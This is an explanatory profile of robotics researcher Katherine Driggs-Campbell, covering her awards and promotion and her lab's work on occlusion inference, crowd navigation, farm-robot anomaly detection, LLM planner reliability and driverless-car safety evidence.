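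In 2024 she won the department's Ronald W. Pratt award for outstanding teaching. According to Illinois ECE's *Teaching Awards*, current and former students nominate teachers, and the department then collects letters from colleagues and from former students who have moved on to graduate work or industry. The award therefore depends partly on how useful former students found the teaching later, which end-of-term student ratings can't measure. Her end-of-term ratings also put her on the university's list of excellent teachers in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

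### Research honors

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the field's main professional society, gave Driggs-Campbell its Early Academic Career Award in 2023. The society cited her work designing autonomous systems that function outside the laboratory and "interact safely with people". The award is for academics who have had a major impact on robotics or automation and are less than seven years past their highest degree, according to the society's *Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation*. Driggs-Campbell was about six years past hers. She told Wyllie that she was "really, really blown away" and credited the mentors at Illinois who had supported her research and nominated her. Also in 2023, the engineering college named her a Bruning Family Faculty Fellow.

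Her two most prominent paper prizes were for papers with other first authors. The George N. Saridis Best Transactions Paper Award, also in 2023, went to a 2020 paper by Hoel, Driggs-Campbell, Wolff, Laine and Kochenderfer in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*. It combines planning and reinforcement learning to help an automated car make decisions such as when to change lanes. The car simulates possible futures before it acts, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning helps it choose which futures to simulate. The paper probably grew out of her time at Stanford, since Kochenderfer is the last author.

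The other prize was for the best paper in human-robot interaction at the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). It went to *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition* (2025), by Luo, Peng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Illinois. Driggs-Campbell was the fifth of seven authors, and Kaiwen Hong, a doctoral student in her lab, was the fourth.

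The paper deals with imitation learning in which a person steers a robot arm by remote control to produce the examples. People usually need practice before their examples are any good, so the researchers train the person and an assistive program together from the start. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE ICRA Best Paper Award on Human-Robot Interaction* cites the paper for letting the two share control of the robot's end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm, which makes collecting data more efficient. HG-DAgger, by contrast, gives control to either the person or the learner at any moment. That suits a car in danger, where a clear handover is important, but the two can safely share control of an arm picking up a cup.

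Haonan Chen was first author of a paper from her lab that was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. The paper was about stowing, the task of fitting objects into a crowded space.

### Tenure and present role

In September 2025 the department announced that Driggs-Campbell was now an associate professor with indefinite tenure and had won a Campus Distinguished Promotion Award (Mehta, 2025, *ECE congratulates faculty on recent promotions*). Each year the university's promotion committee gives this award to a small share of the people it promotes, for exceptional quality of work and overall achievement, and each winner receives a fund for scholarly activities. The University of Illinois' *Distinguished Promotions* lists ten winners for 2025, in fields as different as music and plant biology. Five of them, including Driggs-Campbell, had become associate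 professors. The award is probably the best evidence of how her university rates her own contribution, because the committee judges a whole record, while a paper prize goes to everyone on the paper.

By late 2025 she had published 20 journal papers and 60 peer-reviewed conference papers, nearly all with co-authors. She was also an associate editor for two of the largest robotics conferences from 2019 to 2023, and she co-chaired a workshop on the algorithmic foundations of robotics in 2024.

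Some university pages still show her title from before the promotion. A February 2026 news item from the Grainger College of Engineering (2026) described her as an assistant professor, but her department profile at the University of Illinois has the correct title.

In 2025 she also became associate director for robotics at the university's Center for Autonomy, according to her curriculum vitae. The center runs shared robotics laboratories and a professional master's degree in autonomy and robotics. An older University of Illinois page, *Leadership*, lists the computer scientist Kris Hauser as associate director for robotics and Geir Dullerud as the center's director. Mitra now holds Dullerud's post, and Driggs-Campbell probably succeeded Hauser.

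In this job, she helps lead a center whose work overlaps closely with her own. Mitra reports in *From the Director* that the center's master's program has 47 graduates. Its facilities include a newer automated Gem vehicle and a 100-by-60-foot indoor arena where a motion-capture system tracks flying and ground robots.

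## The lab's research and her public statements on safety

By 2023 the lab was working on farms, roads, crowds and factories, and Driggs-Campbell told Wyllie that she next wanted to study larger groups of people and robots, and why they collaborate.

Occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view, is a problem in several of these areas. A parked van can hide a pedestrian, one person in a crowd can hide another, and leaves can cover a farm robot's sensors.

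### People as sensors

A self-driving car that treats hidden space as empty is dangerous, but if it treats that space as occupied, it will hardly move in a busy street. Human drivers do better partly because they watch each other. If the car in the next lane brakes before a crosswalk, someone is probably stepping out in front of it.

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, turned this into a method. Driggs-Campbell, who had just moved to Stanford, shared first authorship with Oladapo Afolabi of Berkeley. The method uses an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied. It has three steps:

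1. A program sorts recorded driving into ten typical patterns, using the distance to the crosswalk and the car's speed and acceleration over the last half second.
2. For each cell of the map, it counts how often each pattern occurs when the cell is occupied and when it is empty.
3. On the road, the automated car identifies the pattern of the driver ahead and updates the hidden cells.

The update is Bayes' rule:

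$$p(m_i\mid x,z,a)=\frac{p(a\mid m_i)\,p(m_i\mid x,z)}{p(a)}$$

Here $m_i$ is the state of cell $i$, $x$ and $z$ are the car's data on itself and its surroundings, and $a$ is the other driver's behavior. In an invented example, a hidden cell has a 10% chance of containing a pedestrian. Drivers brake sharply 60% of the time when someone is there and 5% of the time when no one is. If the driver brakes sharply, the chance rises to $0.06/(0.06+0.045)$, or 57%. If not, it falls to about 4%.

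The researchers had five people drive a simulated car toward a crosswalk 1,440 times, at 10 to 15 miles per hour. In half of the runs, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down or stood there. The researchers then scored how far each map was from the truth, with 0 as a perfect match. Maps that used the driver's behavior averaged 0.17, compared with 1.09 for ordinary maps. By the end of the runs, the scores were closer, at 0.29 and 0.38, probably because the pedestrian was often in plain view by then.

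The results on real video were more mixed. Afolabi and colleagues used a public collection of 346 short clips of crosswalk scenes and measured how much probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position. A map with no information about the pedestrian assigned it 0.064. The method assigned it 0.257, four times as much, when the driver had stopped, but only 0.080 when the driver was slowing down. Speeding up made almost no difference. When the driver was moving fast, the probability fell to 0.002, about a thirtieth of the uninformed map's figure.

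Afolabi and colleagues explain that a steady speed reveals little about what is hidden, and that their data had few examples of it. But the weakness is serious, because a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian also keeps moving fast. An automated car that trusted this driver would become less careful just when the pedestrian was in most danger. A cautious engineer could let other drivers' behavior raise the estimated risk but never lower it, though the car would then wait at some clear crossings.

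### Several drivers at once

The first method used only the nearest driver ahead and gave one map for each pattern of behavior. A driver at a steady speed could be on an open road or in flowing traffic, and a single map blends the two possibilities. Itkina, Mun and colleagues addressed both limits in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021). Masha Itkina and Kochenderfer were at Stanford, and Ye-Ji Mun and Driggs-Campbell were at Illinois.

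Their neural network learns 100 typical layouts of the 20-by-30-meter area ahead of a driver. From one second of the driver's motion, it estimates the probability of each layout. When a driver was braking, the two most likely layouts both showed something ahead. When a driver kept a steady speed, the two most likely layouts had similar probabilities, though one showed traffic and the other an open lane.

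The next step combines the estimates from all visible drivers, using a theory of evidence that separates conflicting information from missing information. If a driver's behavior implies a probability $p$ that a cell is occupied, the method divides its belief about the cell into three parts:

$$m(\text{occupied})=0.95\,p,\qquad m(\text{free})=0.95\,(1-p),\qquad m(\text{unknown})=0.05$$

If two drivers each imply an 80% chance that a cell is occupied, the combination rule multiplies their beliefs, discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, which gives about 92%. If one driver implies 80% and the other 20%, the result is 50%. A cell about which no driver reveals anything also ends up at 50%, but all of its belief is in "unknown", whereas the conflicting drivers leave nearly all of it split between "occupied" and "free". Itkina and colleagues convert the beliefs back to ordinary probabilities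 at the end, so a planning program that received only the final map couldn't distinguish these two cases.

The rule also treats each driver's behavior as independent evidence. In one test scene, four drivers had stopped for a hidden passing car, and the method correctly marked the space around that car as occupied. But drivers in a queue often stop only because the car in front has stopped. The rule would then count one driver's reaction several times and produce an overconfident estimate.

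The researchers tested the method on recordings of real traffic at an intersection without signals, treating each of 578 cars in turn as the automated one. They compared it with the original method, which they extended to several drivers, and with a variant that allows more than one possible map. The table shows how often each method was right about the hidden cells it had an estimate for.

| Method | All hidden cells | Occupied cells | Free cells |
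|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, extended to several drivers | 68.2% | 83.4% | 68.0% |
| Variant with several possible maps | 66.3% | 83.8% | 66.0% |
| New method | 72.2% | 66.0% | 72.2% |

The new method was more accurate overall because most hidden cells were free, but it was much worse at finding the occupied ones. Itkina and colleagues point out that the older methods tend to predict "occupied" in these regions. They also report that the new method captures the layout of the hidden area best, though it scored only slightly better than the original method (1.35 against 1.40, where lower is better). For a car about to turn across traffic, missing a hidden vehicle is far worse than waiting when the lane is empty. By that standard, the original method may be safer despite its lower overall accuracy.

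Accuracy rose to 77.4% when the researchers counted the best of the new method's three most likely maps. That is a fair test of whether the right answer is among the three, but a car on the road couldn't determine which one was right. The method is fast enough for driving, at 56 updates per second compared with ten for a typical perception system.

### From a better map to a safer path

Neither of these papers tested whether a better map leads to safer movement. Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, did so for a robot in a crowd. This is harder than inferring what is hidden at an intersection, because people on foot can move in any direction. The robot learns in simulation, where the complete map is available for training:

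1. A teacher network learns to compress complete maps, including the people whom the robot can't see, into a short list of numbers.
2. A student network receives only the robot's partial view, as four maps from the last second. It learns to produce the same numbers as the teacher.
3. The policy takes the student's numbers, along with the robot's velocity and its position relative to its goal, and chooses a movement.

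The training penalty for the student is $\|z^G-z^O\|^2$, the squared distance between the teacher's numbers $z^G$ and the student's numbers $z^O$. If someone was visible within the last second, the student can estimate where that person is now. Otherwise, it has to rely on clues such as a visible person slowing down or taking a detour.

The student and the policy train together through reinforcement learning. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 5 for a collision. It also loses a little for coming within 25 centimeters of someone, and gains a little for each step toward the goal.

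Mun and colleagues also tried penalizing the student for errors in the map that the teacher's decoder produced from the student's numbers. The maps became more accurate, but the robot navigated worse, so they dropped this penalty. A likely reason is that the penalty covers the whole map equally, while navigation depends mainly on the people near the robot's path.

In the simulation, six people started around a circle with a four-meter radius and walked to the opposite side. The robot's goal was in the middle, where people were most likely to block its view of one another. The robot could see only three meters. The people avoided one another but ignored the robot, so that it could not learn to drive straight ahead and rely on them to step aside.

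The resulting policy avoided collisions about as well as one that could see everyone. Mun and colleagues then transferred it successfully to a Turtlebot 2i, a small wheeled research robot. But the simulated people followed a standard formula for avoiding collisions, so they reacted much more regularly than a real crowd would. A real person may slow down to read a message, and a robot trained on the formula could mistake that for a sign that someone was hidden.

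The lab has kept studying robots in crowds. *HEIGHT*, a paper by Shuijing Liu and others about robots in crowded, constrained places, came out as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2026, according to dblp.

### Farm robots and calls for help

HG-DAgger, the training method from Driggs-Campbell's Stanford years, needs a person to watch one car constantly. A farmer with a dozen robots in the field can't watch them all that closely, so each robot has to recognize when it needs help. This requires anomaly detection, which means recognizing that a situation is abnormal or that a failure is coming.

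Tianchen Ji was first author of the lab's early papers on anomaly detection. He wrote *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (2020) with Sri Theja Vuppala, Girish Chowdhary and Driggs-Campbell, and *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2022) with Arun Narenthiran Sivakumar, Chowdhary and Driggs-Campbell. A reactive detector raises the alarm once the robot is in trouble, while a proactive one warns early enough for the robot to stop or call someone. Combining sensors is useful in a field because a leaf may cover one sensor but not another. In 2023 Andre Schreiber, Ji and others published a proactive detector designed specifically for occlusion.

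The lab has also studied the person who answers a robot's call. The Human-Centered Autonomy Lab's *Publications* lists two papers on this role from 2022, one about how a supervisor can best assist several robots and the other about using sound to supervise fleets of farm robots. False alarms are especially disruptive in a fleet. If each of ten robots raises one every 20 minutes, the supervisor gets a false alarm every two minutes on average, and will probably start to ignore them.

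### Language models as planners

More recently the lab has turned to foundation models, large models trained on broad data that engineers can adapt to many tasks. A language model of this kind can write a plan for a robot, but it can also hallucinate. In a chatbot, a hallucination is usually a plausible but false statement. That definition doesn't fit plans well, because an instruction such as "open the left drawer" is neither true nor false.

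Neeloy Chakraborty, Melkior Ornik and Driggs-Campbell reviewed the problem in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "a flexible definition". Some flexibility seems necessary because a plan can be bad without containing a factual error. If a kitchen robot is asked to warm up soup and plans to open a microwave that isn't there, the plan contains a factual error. If it plans to put the soup in the real microwave in a metal pot, a checker would need to know the rules of the task to catch the mistake.

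How an engineer can check a plan also depends on access to the model. With full access, a detector can examine the model's internal activity. With less access, it may still be able to use the probabilities that the model gave to its words. When only the text is available, the engineer can ask the same question several times and look for disagreement, much as EnsembleDAgger compares the answers of several networks. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident.

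Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell also worked with John Pohovey on *Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners* (2025). The paper applies the search for likely failures, which Driggs-Campbell had worked on for cars, to language models whose inner workings the tester can't see.

### How safe is a driverless car?

In February 2026 Driggs-Campbell said that no agreed standard or test exists for validating how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers, according to the Grainger College of Engineering. Earlier that month Waymo and Tesla had urged Congress to set federal safety standards, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The companies also had a commercial reason to want them. A Tesla vice president told senators that differing state rules left companies in uncertainty.

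There is good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, compared the two in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Per mile, the driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police.

This result is consistent with Driggs-Campbell's point that there is no agreed test. Such a test would settle in advance which crashes count, which human drivers to compare with and how large the difference has to be. These choices may not change the conclusion when the gap is as wide as Waymo's, but they could easily change it for a company whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers. The IIHS study also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

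Crash records also cover only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Her colleague Sayan Mitra made this point on the Illinois Public Media radio program *Do self-driving cars have a future in Illinois?*. Mitra called the data "genuinely impressive", citing a study of about 56 million miles that found 85% fewer serious injuries. But those miles came from cities with favorable weather, and snow, ice and even road salt can degrade a car's sensors.

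The study that Mitra cited is also too small for a reliable comparison of the risk of death. Traffic in the United States kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause less than one death, on average, over 56 million miles. The expected number is probably even lower on city streets, where cars move slowly. Companies also keep changing their software, so some of the miles were driven by versions that are no longer on the road.

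Mitra compared the situation with aviation, where an independent authority checks flight software against specific safety objectives before an aircraft may fly. On *Interests*, an older University of Illinois page about her research, Driggs-Campbell similarly writes that developers need to understand where an autonomous system is vulnerable, and how likely it is to fail, before they release it to the public. Adaptive stress testing looks for these vulnerabilities. Developers can use crash records to estimate the likelihood of failure, at least for common crashes, but only once the cars are already driving among people.
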